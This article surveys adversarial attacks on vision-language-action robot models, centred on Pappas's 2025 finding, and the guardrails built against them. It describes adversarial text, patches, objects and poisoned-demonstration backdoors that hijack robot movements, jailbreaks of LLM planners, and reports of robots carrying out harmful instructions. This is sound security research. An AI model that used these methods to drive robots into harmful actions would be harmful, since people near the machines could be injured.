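# George J. Pappas on adversarial attacks against vision-language-action robot models

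## How a vision-language-action model turns words into movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In June 2025, George J. Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania and seven co-authors reported that an attacker can make a robot perform arbitrary actions by altering the text given to its VLA model. In their 2026 survey of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues describe this as hijacking the robot's whole action space.

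Pappas is the UPS Foundation Professor of Transportation in electrical and systems engineering at Penn, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). He works on control theory, which studies how to keep a machine's behaviour within set bounds, and on formal methods, which check a system against requirements written in mathematical logic. His group used both in RoboGuard, a guardrail that rewrites safety rules as statements in logic. A guardrail is a component outside the controlling model that checks or changes what the robot is about to do. Such methods have rather little to work with in a VLA model because of how it is built.

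### From camera image to motor command

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in *RT-2*. They trained vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, to output robot actions as well. They started with these models because image and text models learn from billions of examples on the web, and the researchers thought robot recordings were unlikely to match that amount in the near future.

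Nearly all VLA models since then have the same three parts. The first, an image encoder, cuts the camera picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers representing its content. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, runs two encoders side by side, one better at spatial detail and the other at the meaning of a scene. A small network called a projector then converts the encoder output into the format a language model takes as input.

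Li and colleagues write that developers usually freeze the encoder during robot training, or adjust it only lightly, to preserve what it learned from web images. But *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that adjusting the encoder was crucial to good performance, perhaps because an encoder trained only on web images misses the fine spatial detail that precise control needs.

The language backbone, a large language model (LLM) such as Llama 2 in OpenVLA, then receives the image patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence. It combines information across that sequence, so it can connect the words "red block" with the patches that show one. Some models also feed in the robot's joint angles. The backbone supplies general knowledge that no robot dataset contains, but Li and colleagues point out that it also brings the known weaknesses of LLMs to manipulated text.

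Finally, an action decoder turns the backbone's output into a command, typically how far to move and rotate the robot's hand and how far to open the gripper. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the network runs again. The largest version of RT-2 ran this loop one to three times a second, and OpenVLA runs it about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card.

Mistakes can grow because each movement changes the next image. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how an error in the observation produces an error in the action, which changes the viewpoint and therefore the observation used for the next action. The network also receives the instruction on every pass, so altered text keeps affecting the robot's actions for as long as it remains in the input.

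### Training by imitation

Researchers call the finished model a policy and write it as a conditional probability:

π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l)

This is the probability of action a at time t, given the observations o up to that time and the instruction l. The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Many models use only the latest image rather than the full history.)

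Training usually consists of imitation. People steer a robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records the images and movements and someone attaches a description such as "put the cup on the plate". The training procedure then adjusts θ to make the following quantity small, averaged over all demonstrations:

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l)

If the model gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.5, that step adds about 0.69 to the total, while a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. The more likely the model makes the demonstrator's choices, the better it does by this measure. OpenVLA's training went through 970,000 demonstrations 27 times.

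The formula has no term for harm. An action scores well if a demonstrator took it in that situation under that instruction. Training includes no examples of declining unless the dataset contains instructions that a person ought to decline.

### Three ways of producing an action

An LLM writes by choosing tokens (words or fragments of words) one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. RT-2 and OpenVLA produce movements the same way. They divide the range of each movement dimension into 256 bins and assign a token to each bin. OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with these tokens. It needs seven tokens per step, which *SCALE* (2026) lists as three for position (x, y and z), three for rotation (roll, pitch and yaw) and one for the gripper.

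An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that sideways movements in the training data run from 40 mm left to 40 mm right per step. Each bin then covers 80/256, or about 0.31 mm, and the token for bin 200 (counting from zero at the far left) moves the hand about 22.7 mm to the right. Six more tokens complete the command. The number of possible commands at a single step is

256^7 = 72,057,594,037,927,936 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16

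That figure somewhat overstates the variety of the robot's movements, since most of these commands differ from their neighbours by a fraction of a millimetre. Still, the model is not limited to a short list of approved behaviours. "Arbitrary actions" here means that an attacker who controls the seven tokens controls the commanded movement for that step.

Generating actions as tokens is slow because each token requires its own pass through the decoder. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) report that OpenVLA takes a third of a second to generate a single action on a data-centre chip. They replaced token prediction with regression, adding a small network that outputs the movement values directly. Training minimises the average absolute difference between those values and the demonstrator's. They also had the model predict a "chunk" of eight successive actions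 in one pass, which would have taken 56 passes at seven tokens per action. Together, the changes made action generation 26 times as fast, and average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

Flow matching, the remaining method, starts from random numbers and pushes them towards a plausible movement in small steps. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used it to produce chunks of 50 actions. During training they mixed demonstrated chunks with random noise and taught the network, v, the direction that leads from the noise back to the demonstration. To act, the model begins with pure noise A and applies the following update ten times, with τ marking progress from 0 to 1 and o now covering the images, the instruction and the joint angles:

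A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 · v_θ(A^τ, o)

Flow matching is appealing because it can represent several good actions at once. If half the demonstrators go past a cup on the left and half on the right, a regression model may produce a path in between that matches neither, whereas a flow model can produce a path on one side. This advantage may not hold in practice. Kim and colleagues found that regression performed about as well as diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, and ran faster.

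Black and colleagues report control at up to 50 commands a second. At that rate, a full chunk of 50 commands lasts one second. The robot does not use new images while it carries out a chunk, an interval that Li and colleagues call a blind spot.

*Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes a shift from action tokens towards diffusion and flow. Security research has lagged behind this shift. Most of the attack and defence studies that Li and colleagues surveyed used OpenVLA, an action-token model, as their main target.

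### LLM planners, and the plan that a VLA model lacks

In many other robots, an LLM acts as a planner, choosing from a list of commands such as "go to" or "pick up" that other software carries out. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's software into modules, including planning (what to do) and policy (which action to take now). An LLM typically serves as the planning module, while a VLA model handles both planning and policy.

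The difference matters for security because a person or a program can read a planner's output before the robot moves. Asked to fetch a drink, a planner might produce "go to kitchen, pick up cup, go to sofa". Liu and colleagues describe this point as a natural security checkpoint. It doesn't guarantee safety by itself. In 2024, Pappas and other researchers showed that attackers could use prompts to make LLM planners produce harmful behaviour on real robots, including the four-legged Unitree Go2. But a check at this point could still catch a harmful plan.

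A VLA model turns pixels and words into numbers that specify an action, without writing down a plan, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the action itself may be the only place to enforce a limit. Some systems do write down part of a plan. Black and colleagues also ran π0 with a second model that broke a long task into short written instructions for π0 to follow. An observer can inspect those instructions, but not the reasons for each movement.

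### Why refusal does not carry over

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, such as one for a bomb recipe, by teaching them to write a refusal. A VLA model doesn't write sentences when it performs a robot task. Brohan and colleagues made this restriction explicit in RT-2 by allowing the model to choose only valid action tokens whenever the prompt called for a movement, so it could not write a refusal.

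A motor command also carries no visible sign of harm. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave models simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, with either a harmless reason or a harmful one, such as making a dog sick. The required movement was the same in both cases. π0.5, the successor to π0, completed 97.1% of the tasks with harmless reasons and 95.4% of those whose instructions stated the harm outright. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed whenever the instruction included a reason, harmless or harmful, so its failures reflect incompetence rather than caution.

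Karne and Balaji also applied a simple statistical test to the internals of the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on. The test could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. After robot training, its score for implied harm fell by 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. They acknowledge that the network may still hold the information in a form the test cannot detect, but the information evidently did not change what the robot did.

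Models with thorough safety training also refuse fewer hazardous requests when controlling a robot than in text, so thin robot training is probably not the whole problem. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven leading general-purpose models, none of them a VLA model, on five hazardous tasks. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Poor perception explains some of the drop, as models often failed to recognise the dangerous object. It cannot explain all of it, because refusals stayed at 18% when the prompt listed the objects by name.

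A model can nevertheless learn to refuse in action. In a test on a real robot arm, *HazardArena* (2026) compared π0 trained on safe tasks alone with π0 trained on data that included examples of refusal. The completion rate for unsafe tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks held steady at 46.0% and 47.4%. Low completion is imperfect evidence of refusal, since a robot that fumbles its grip also fails to complete a dangerous task, but fumbling would have lowered success on safe tasks too. The inability to refuse therefore seems to come more from training data than from architecture. These results do not establish whether such training would withstand text designed to defeat it.

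### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial input is text or an image that an attacker has altered to make a model produce the output they want. It need not look threatening or make sense to a reader. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. By this definition, a VLA model without refusal training cannot be jailbroken, but researchers use the term loosely, and Li and colleagues classify text attacks on VLA models as "semantic jailbreaks."

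Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues add a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box access is hard to get for a company's private model, but an attacker can get it for OpenVLA by downloading the model.

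Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. The rate depends on where they look for that behaviour, and Liu and colleagues recommend separate rates for the plan and for the final state of the world. If 100 attacks on an LLM planner yield 60 dangerous plans, but the robot carries only 24 of them through to the dangerous result, the rates are 60% and 24%. A VLA model has no plan to score, so the nearest equivalent is to measure separately whether the model output the attacker's chosen command at a given step and whether the robot ended up doing what the attacker intended.

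## What the 2025 paper found and how far the finding reaches

The June 2025 paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, reported that adversarial text in a robot's instruction can make a VLA model output movement commands of the attacker's choosing. The attacker needs white-box access to find text that works, but has to enter it only once, at the start of the task. (This account of the finding rests on later surveys and on papers that re-ran or extended the attack.)

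Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues write in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that the attack made OpenVLA take specific low-level actions and keep taking them over many steps. A low-level action is the command for a single step, such as "move the hand this far to the right". The camera picture changes after every step, so text that worked for only one picture would stop working almost at once.

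### What "arbitrary actions" means

On OpenVLA, the attacker's choice extends to combinations of the seven action tokens that no demonstrator ever produced and no user would ask for.

Persistence matters because a single command moves the robot very little. The invented robot's hand, for example, moves 22.7 mm to the right on one token. If the attacker repeats that command at OpenVLA's six steps a second, the hand travels about 136 mm a second and crosses a 60 cm table in under five seconds.

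This differs from jailbreaking a chatbot to produce forbidden text, where the attacker must overcome a refusal and would accept many different answers. Most VLA models have no refusal to overcome, but the attacker wants one exact command. A robot also carries out its model's output directly, whereas forbidden text has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. However, an attacker who controls the command still needs the right surroundings to do damage, because the same 22.7 mm movement is harmless over an empty table and dangerous next to a pan of hot oil.

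### How it differs from the 2024 jailbreaks

In 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues, including Pappas, jailbroke robots run by LLM planners. Their attack, RoboPAIR, searched for prompts automatically. Gong and colleagues report that it worked on robots including the wheeled Clearpath Jackal and the Unitree Go2, and Li and colleagues describe high success rates at several levels of access, including black-box.

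A planner's harmful answer is useless to an attacker if the robot cannot execute it. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains that ordinary chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots because the resulting program contains logical errors or calls functions that do not exist. Liu and colleagues write that an attack succeeds only if the model accepts the harmful aim, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the robot can carry out the plan. Even a sound plan can fail because an object is out of reach or a collision limit stops the arm.

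The 2025 attack lets an attacker control individual movements rather than choose from a list of commands. It also bypasses the written plan that a guardrail such as RoboGuard could inspect. But far fewer people could carry it out because it requires the model's parameters, whereas anyone who can talk to a robot can try a black-box jailbreak.

### From a chosen command to a physical result

Puthumanaillam and colleagues argue that holding a model to one action does not give an attacker control over what the robot accomplishes. To put a bowl on a plate, for example, a robot has to reach, grasp, lift, carry, align and release, and no single command can achieve this, however long the attacker sustains it.

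Some kinds of harm don't require the robot to complete a task. An arm that keeps moving sideways can knock over a kettle or strike someone's hand. Whether it does depends largely on factors outside the model, such as force limits, collision checks and whether a person can reach the emergency stop. The 2025 result therefore shows that an attacker can control the model's output, which is one necessary part of a physical attack.

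Liu and colleagues report that the 2025 paper included tests in simulation and on a real robot, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list no physical test for it in *AttackVLA*. They also complain that researchers had tried most attacks only in simulation.

### Dependence on access and model type

*AttackVLA* also provides the most useful independent check. It re-ran the 2025 attack on three models in the LIBERO simulator and counted a success when the arm stayed still throughout the episode. The attack succeeded in 79.05% of trials on OpenVLA, 6.92% on SpatialVLA and none on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates action tokens. These success rates apply only to keeping the arm still, not to arbitrary actions.

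The researchers suggest that models with simple bins for their actions, like OpenVLA, are easier to attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also class SpatialVLA as using bins. A result on OpenVLA evidently does not automatically carry over to other VLA models.

The other large restriction is the access the attack needs. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) points out that the 2025 attack requires the target's parameters and action space, so it cannot be used against a closed system. Anyone can download OpenVLA, so this limit matters mainly for private models, and several later attacks need much less access.

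### Later attacks that make a robot fail

Most later work studies attacks that make the robot fail at its task. This is the easier goal because a robot can fail in many different ways, even at picking up a cup, and the attacker only has to cause one of them.

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) cut task success by up to 100% in simulation by putting a small, colourful patch in the camera's view. Two versions of their attack aimed to destabilise the robot, and a third aimed to steer its path. When the *AttackVLA* researchers repeated all three, OpenVLA failed in 94% to 100% of runs and SpatialVLA in 39% to 55%. They could run only the steering version on π0-FAST, which failed in 25% of runs.

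In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, Lu, Yu and colleagues designed a single patch to work on models the attacker has never seen. They report that it transfers across models, tasks and viewpoints, including in physical tests.

How strong that transfer is depends on the comparison. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured how often π0-FAST failed in simulation, including two baselines that many studies omit. The model failed in 14.5% of runs with no patch and 20.8% with a "clean" patch. With Lu and colleagues' patch, it failed in 26.0%, about five percentage points more than with the clean one. The same study recorded a 58.0% failure rate under Wang and colleagues' steering attack, more than twice the figure in *AttackVLA* for the same model and simulator. Because the two studies differ so much, I would not put much weight on any single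 success rate in this field.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence from a physical robot. On a real arm running OpenVLA, a printed patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

An attacker can also use an object. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues placed a textured sphere with a 3 cm radius in the robot's workspace and tested π0 and RDT, a diffusion model for two-armed robots, on 13 simulated tasks. Average success fell by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the difficulty of the scene. They used only the models' outputs, but the search took about a week on a data-centre chip for each pairing of model and task.

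The 2025 paper emphasises that success dropped to about 2% in cluttered scenes. But success rates there were only 33.5% and 35.4% before the sphere appeared, and the loss in percentage points was no larger than in simple scenes. The results on a real two-armed robot are more informative. Success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0.

Text attacks no longer need white-box access either. *SABER* describes small black-box edits to instructions, tested on six VLA models in LIBERO. The edits reduced task success by 20.6%, made action sequences 55% longer and raised constraint violations by 33%. The rise in constraint violations is probably the most relevant to safety, since a robot can fail at a task without breaking any limit on its behaviour.

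Failure can still be dangerous when someone depends on the robot. *AttackVLA* tested FreezeVLA, an image attack that left the arm motionless in 95.4% of trials on OpenVLA and 59.8% on π0-FAST. A frozen arm is safe in many settings, but not if it is holding something heavy above a person.

### Later attacks that make a robot do a chosen thing

A robot can fail a task without being under the attacker's control, so *Hidden in Plain Sight* supplements the failure rate with a measure called attack precision, based on the share of steps at which the robot's action matches the attacker's target. A robot that moves at random might fail every task and still score close to zero on this measure.

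Puthumanaillam and colleagues set a harder test, in which the robot must end in a physical state the attacker chose. Their edited instructions still read like the original command and never mention the attacker's goal. In one example, a robot told to put a bowl on the stove put it on a plate instead. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot failed the original task and completed the attacker's.

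The edits changed an average of 3.4 characters and succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine models. On π0-FAST, where the re-run of the 2025 attack had scored zero, they succeeded 95.6% of the time. The earlier zero was evidently due to the limits of that one attack, not to any general resistance in the model.

These rates cover only episodes in which the model could do both tasks when asked openly, and this filter matters for weaker models. OpenVLA completed the original task in 76.5% of cases and the attacker's task in 69.4%, so it could do both in between 45.9% and 69.4% of cases. Its 91.8% attack success rate therefore corresponds to about 42% to 64% of all cases. For π0.5, a more capable model, the same calculation gives 84% to 89%. Better models may be easier to misuse in this way because they are competent at the attacker's task too.

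The filter also limits what "chosen" means. The researchers showed that text can redirect a model to another ordinary task it already performs well, but not that text can make the model carry out a complex harmful sequence it never learned.

They also tested three models on a real tabletop arm, where success on the original tasks collapsed under attack. However, they searched for the attack text on the robot itself, and they acknowledge that assuming this access may overstate what an attacker could do to a system that restricts it. One simple precaution, replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a list of approved tasks, cut attack success on π0.5 from 95.1% to 7.4% in one set of simulated tasks. But it also prevents users from asking for anything outside the list, which removes much of the reason for using a VLA model.

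An attacker who can tamper with training data can instead plant a backdoor, so that a trigger sets off a full sequence of movements the attacker has chosen. *AttackVLA* did this by altering a small share of the demonstrations, 4% in its real-robot test. The trigger produced the chosen sequence in 58.4% of simulated trials on average and in 50% of trials on a real arm. A backdoor can teach the model new behavior, which adversarial text cannot do, but the attacker needs access before training ends.

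### What remains poorly measured

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. Of the attack records, 30 date from 2026 and 25 concern VLA models. One record can cover several parts of a robot system, so the counts overlap.

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
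| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Robot software, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Position, joint angles and other state data | 4 | 8 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and retrieved context | 2 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues warn that these numbers measure researchers' attention, not real-world risk. Attacks on cameras and actions are popular partly because they are easy to score in a simulator. Memory has only two attack records, yet a robot that stores malicious text could retrieve it in many later tasks. The text in the 2025 attack, by contrast, stops working once it is removed from the instruction.

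The survey also finds that much of the evidence still comes from simulation, which tends to idealise vision, dynamics, communication delays and safety stops. It recommends reporting what access the attacker needed and how well the robot performed when not under attack. For physical tests, it recommends low speeds, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

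## Defences from Pappas's group and what they could do for these models

Every attack described so far works by changing a model's output, so a guardrail can help even when an attacker fully controls the model. Pappas's group has built two guardrails: RoboGuard, which checks plans, and CORE, which limits movement. The group tested neither on a VLA model, so the guardrails' value against the 2025 attack can only be inferred.

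### RoboGuard checks the plan

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues describe RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots run by LLM planners. Before the robot starts work, a designer gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's commands and some general rules, such as "do not harm others". As the robot moves, it builds a map of the places it can reach and the objects it has seen. An LLM reads the rules and the map and works out how the rules apply in that place. This LLM never receives the user's instructions, so a jailbreak prompt can't reach it directly.

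The LLM writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a notation for which actions may occur and in what order. If the map contains a construction area, for example, the LLM might write:

G(¬goto(construction_area))

G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go there. The notation can also express sequences, so a rule against blocking an exit can allow the robot into the doorway as long as it later moves on.

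The second stage is a program that uses no LLM. It combines the rules into one formula, converts the formula into a state machine and runs the plan through it one action at a time. If the machine finishes in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that follows the safety rules. In the published algorithm, one forbidden step is enough to discard the whole plan, although the paper describes this approach as respecting the user's wishes as far as safety allows.

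Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this stage never passes a plan that breaks the rules it received. The proof doesn't cover whether the LLM wrote the right rules, and the failures occurred in that step. The LLM missed some rules that involved complicated timing and others that depended on subtle meanings, such as the fact that a hammer can be a weapon.

The tests used a planner based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind current ones, and the same model wrote the safety rules. The researchers chose seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone, and worded each in ten ways. They ran the 70 prompts in three simulated environments, for 210 trials per attack.

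| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fixed fictional story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, seeing RoboGuard's verdicts | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also seeing the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, also seeing the safety rules | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, seeing all of these | – | 5.2% |

The best-informed attacker did about twice as well as ordinary RoboPAIR, but still failed about 95% of the time. The planner completed every safe task with or without RoboGuard. When the researchers made the LLM write its rules without step-by-step reasoning, attack success in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

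On a real Clearpath Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. Zero successes in 35 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, so the result agrees with the simulations and doesn't show that RoboGuard works better on real robots.

These attackers could read the map but not alter it. If someone hid a person from the robot's camera, the person would not appear on the map, and the LLM would have no information from which to write a rule about them. The researchers acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

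### CORE limits the movement

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, February 2026) presents CORE, which works directly from camera images. A vision-language model names safe and unsafe areas in each image using four terms: on, near, around and between. In a hospital corridor, it might mark the floor as safe and the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe. In a warehouse, it might forbid the gaps between traffic cones in a line.

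A second model finds the named objects in the image, and depth measurements place them on a floor grid with 20 cm cells. CORE treats a cell as safe if at least half of the observations of that cell are marked safe.

A control barrier function then keeps the robot out of the unsafe cells. This is a mathematical function, h, that marks out safe states and limits commands so that the robot does not leave them. In CORE, h is the distance in metres from the robot to the edge of the safe area, and it is negative if the robot is already outside. Every command must satisfy this condition:

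dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. If the controller's command breaks the condition, CORE substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

The experiments used α(h) = 0.25h. Suppose that a robot is 1 m from an unsafe area and receives a command to drive straight at it at 0.35 m/s. The condition allows an approach of at most 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 m/s, so CORE slows the robot to that speed. At 0.4 m, the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at the edge it is zero. A robot that always approached as fast as the rule allowed would be at a distance of

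h(t) = e^(−0.25t)

after t seconds. It would have 37 cm left after four seconds and 8 cm after ten, and it would never arrive. Driving parallel to the edge remains unrestricted because it doesn't reduce h.

A computer applies this rule in small steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) gives the step-by-step version, in which h must be at least 1 − γ times its previous value at each step. CORE issues a command every 0.1 seconds, so γ is 0.025 and a robot 1 m away can move at most 2.5 cm closer in one step.

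The limit applies to any command the robot receives, whether it came from a sensible planner, a software bug or adversarial text. Barrier functions are therefore a natural candidate for defending against an attack that gives someone control of individual movements.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on 12 simulated tasks, running each five times. In half of the tasks, they had the controller steer the robot somewhere unsafe. CORE handled 95.0% of the 60 trials correctly, compared with 55.0% for a version that wrote its rules in advance without seeing the scene and 50.0% for obstacle avoidance alone. The two lower scores are at or near the 50% that a filter would get by never intervening, since it would pass all the safe tasks. On the unsafe tasks, CORE scored 93.3%, the version with advance rules 16.6%, and obstacle avoidance 0%.

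CORE handled 86.6% of 30 trials correctly on a real Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Most failures came from missing an object or misjudging where an unsafe area was.

### The conditions on CORE's guarantee

The researchers also derive a guarantee that a robot using CORE will complete at least 90% of its journeys without entering an unsafe area. The guarantee assumes that the robot starts with 4 m of clear space, moves at no more than 0.35 m/s (about a quarter of walking pace) and gets a new result from the vision-language model roughly every three seconds. This gives the model three chances to detect an unsafe area before the robot covers the 4 m.

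The calculation also assumes that each look has a 75% chance of success in every kind of setting. That is below the model's measured rate of 85%, but the researchers say that applying it to every setting is not cautious. A model might succeed almost always in most places but never recognise one particular hazard. More looks would not help in that case, and the researchers calculate that the guarantee could fall to 75%.

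The three-second figure is also optimistic. The model took 4.4 seconds on average in the experiments, which leaves time for only two looks. If the looks were independent, the chance of missing an area every time would rise from 1.6% to 6.3%, still below 10% but by a much smaller margin.

The paper cites its 93.3% success rate on unsafe tasks (28 of 30 trials) as support for the guarantee, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 78% to 99%. An attacker would be a more serious problem, because the guarantee assumes that the model misses hazards by chance, and an adversarial image placed in the scene could make it miss the same hazard every time it looks.

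### Fitting them to a VLA model

RoboGuard needs a readable plan. In some VLA systems, such as the one Black and colleagues built around π0, a second model gives the VLA model short written instructions, and RoboGuard could at most check those. It would then catch a dangerous instruction, but not a dangerous movement made under a harmless one. Speed is another obstacle, because Li and colleagues put defences that reason in language at about one check per second, compared with about 100 per second for a barrier function.

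CORE looks like a better fit. It needs a model of how the robot moves, a barrier function and a proposed command, which could come from any source, including a VLA model. However, the experiments used mobile robots whose controller drove from one waypoint to the next, so it is an inference that CORE could work with a VLA-controlled arm.

CORE would also need a lot of adaptation to work on a robot arm. It discards depth measurements closer than 3 m, which would exclude everything on the table in front of the arm. Its grid is flat, and its 20 cm cells are larger than most things a robot picks up. It takes about five seconds to turn a new image into new limits. It marks every solid object as something to avoid, but an arm has to touch the cup it is picking up.

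### AEGIS, a barrier for robot arms

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AEGIS, a barrier filter designed for VLA models. Given the instruction and the scene, a vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to get in the way. AEGIS locates that object with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it and another around the robot's hand. The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. AEGIS sets α(h) = 10h, so a hand 1 cm from the obstacle can still approach at 10 cm/s. This is far more permissive than CORE's setting, but an arm could hardly work on a crowded table otherwise.

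The researchers added obstacles to LIBERO tasks and ran 1,600 episodes with π0.5. AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unprotected robot often knocked things over and then couldn't finish. The filter's calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, under 2% of the control cycle.

Almost a third of the episodes still included a collision, despite a proof that the hand cannot hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that AEGIS has identified and measured the right object. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to errors in that step, and some to other parts of the arm, which the filter does not protect. They also tested AEGIS on a real arm, but report those results only as a video comparison.

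AEGIS is fast partly because it looks for the obstacle only once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the obstacle then moves. They compared a filter of this kind, which received the obstacle's true starting position, with their own filter, which tracks every object at every step. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the share of episodes with a collision was:

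| Filter on π0.5 | Still obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Obstacle located once | 20.8% | 70.8% |
| All objects tracked at every step | 27.4% | 26.9% |

A filter that checks the workspace only once is close to useless if a person reaches in. Constant tracking solves much of the problem, but it takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step on a robot running at 20 steps a second.

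Both filters also made longer tasks harder. AEGIS cut success on LIBERO's "Long" tasks from 54.3% to 46.3% when it controlled both the position and rotation of the hand. Park and colleagues' filter cut it from an average of 56.3% to 43.2%. This is probably because the filter pushes the arm into positions that rarely appear in the training data, such as high above the table, where the model behaves erratically, and this has more chances to happen in a long task. Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off for barrier functions in general, and note that they tend to block safe actions that are close to the limit.

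Neither study tested adversarial inputs, and both filters may be exposed to them. The vision-language model that chooses the obstacle in AEGIS reads the user's instruction, so text that attacks the robot could also reach that model. RoboGuard avoids this by keeping user text away from its LLM. Park and colleagues' filter infers which object the robot is reaching for from activity inside the VLA model, and exempts that object from the barrier. An attacker who redirected the robot to a different object would presumably get that object exempted.

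A barrier against collisions also cannot stop every outcome an attacker might choose. Puthumanaillam and colleagues made a robot put a bowl on a plate instead of the stove, which the arm could do without hitting anything.

### SafeVLA, training under safety constraints

The alternative is to change the model itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, continued training a robot model in simulated homes, rewarding it for completing tasks while limiting how often it did something unsafe. They counted five types of violation, including damage to fragile objects, contact with dangerous equipment and collisions with things the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see. Training solves this problem:

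maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

J_r is the expected reward, J_c is the expected number of violations per episode and b is the limit. A weight, λ, sets how heavily violations count against the model, and training keeps adjusting it:

λ ← λ + η(J_c − b)

Here η is a small step size. The researchers set b at 20% of the number of violations by FLaRe, a comparison model trained only for task success, which gave a limit of about 2.3 for navigation. If a model averaged five violations, λ would rise, increasing the penalty for each one. Once the average fell below 2.3, λ would fall too, and task success would count for more.

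Across three types of task, SafeVLA reduced total violations by an average of 83.58% compared with FLaRe, and success rose slightly on each. When the researchers set up tasks that no model could complete, FLaRe averaged 71.68 violations per episode and SafeVLA averaged 2.20, which suggests that SafeVLA learned more than how to complete tasks safely.

But a limit on average violations still allows individual ones. On the hardest task, finding an object and picking it up, SafeVLA still averaged about eight violations per episode, down from 43. *ShieldVLA* (2026) identifies these remaining violations as a weakness of this kind of training. Its method trains the model to recover whenever it gets close to an unsafe state, and it reports 57% lower violation costs than SafeVLA.

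SafeVLA requires extra work during training rather than a filter in the robot's control loop. Zhang and colleagues used eight H100 data-centre chips, 15 to 25 million training steps per task, and a simulator that could detect each violation. They started from SPOC, a model that moves around a home by choosing from a set of discrete actions. On a real robot, they demonstrated only one pick-up task and did not report a success rate. *SafeDojo* (2026) points out another drawback: the model has to try unsafe actions to learn to avoid them. It has the model practise in predicted video instead.

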